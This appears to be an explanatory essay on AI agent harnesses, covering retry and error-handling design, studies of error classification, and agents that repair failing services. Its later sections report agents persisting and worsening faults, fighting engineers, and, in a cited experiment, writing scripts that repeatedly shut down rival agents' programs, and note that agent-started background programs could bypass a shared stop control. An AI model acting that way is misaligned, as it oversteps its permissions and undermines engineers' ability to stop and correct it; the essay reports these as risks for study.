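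When a submission times out, the harness can repeat the request if it has a valid key. Otherwise, the model or a person must first find out what happened.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* suggests using a single function to decide how to respond to an error, so that parts of the harness don't work against one another. The function takes the type of error, the number of attempts, the time elapsed and whether a person is watching, and returns one action, such as waiting, switching accounts or stopping. Developers can test it with a table of inputs and expected actions. In the harness it describes, a separate deadline ends the whole episode after about ten minutes if someone is watching and after an hour or more if not.

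Even there, in a test of a continuous overload, the screen showed the ten-minute deadline, but another limit ended the attempt after about 260 seconds. A model that received the wrong deadline could give the employee bad advice, so the division works only if the harness gives the model accurate information.

Some evidence suggests that telling the model what kind of fault occurred helps. Woo and colleagues added software that classified errors and told the model whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. A client that knew the exact kind of fault did even better. On a second benchmark, which also included silent errors, the software made no measurable difference.

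The error message should state the recommended action as well as the cause. Mehan tested a small Llama model on his 21 failures, five times each. It chose the preferred response in 42 of 105 decisions when it saw only the original error, and in 39 when he added a code for the cause. When he also added a sentence stating the recommended action, it chose correctly every time. This shows only that the model can follow an instruction, but that is enough if the harness has already diagnosed the fault.

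Existing tools divide the work in different ways. Google's Agent Development Kit can retry a failed tool up to three times with advice to the model, while OpenAI's kit for building agents turns the failure into a message for the model. Woo and colleagues surveyed such features in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of any of them, so the case for the full division still rests on argument. In ImpasseBench, moving retries into the harness didn't increase the number of solved tasks, so the benefit may be lower costs and less traffic.

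### When the agent is part of the control system

Agents may also be responsible for repairing the service that is down. Boris Tane, who started a company based on this idea, wants agents to respond first when software fails and to call a person only when they can't solve the problem. He argues that they can already do most of the work engineers do on call.

Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents that repair services to work in many cases and to go badly wrong in some. He regards such an agent as a control system, like the automation in an aircraft. A control system must be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity also makes its behaviour harder for people to understand when it fails.

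Tane expects an agent to call a person when it gets stuck. Hochstein worries that it will instead keep trying and make the fault worse, leaving engineers with two problems to understand. He can imagine engineers fighting agents that keep interfering. He expects more capable models to make this harder, because their behaviour will become more complex without becoming more human.

Hochstein is making a prediction and doesn't claim that such an incident has happened. His main evidence is OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, where agents pursued their goals in ways that no colleague would have considered reasonable. An experiment by Anthropic makes the fight with engineers easier to imagine. Three agents each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language, and at first none knew about the others. They took one another's changes for sabotage, and some wrote scripts that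 repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. The outcome varied by model, and 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

AWS argues that teams should automate recovery because relying on people alone scales poorly and can turn routine problems into serious incidents. It also advises teams to rehearse failures every quarter. But the automation it recommends is mostly fixed thresholds, fallbacks and tests, which an engineer can understand much more easily than an agent's reasoning. A company could accept AWS's case for automation and still share Hochstein's concern about giving agents broad permission to make repairs.

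If agents do have that permission, engineers need a way to stop them all at once. The shared gateway provides one for retries, since an engineer can set its retry budget to zero without relying on each agent to stop. This works only if agents can't reach the service by another route, such as a background program an agent started earlier.
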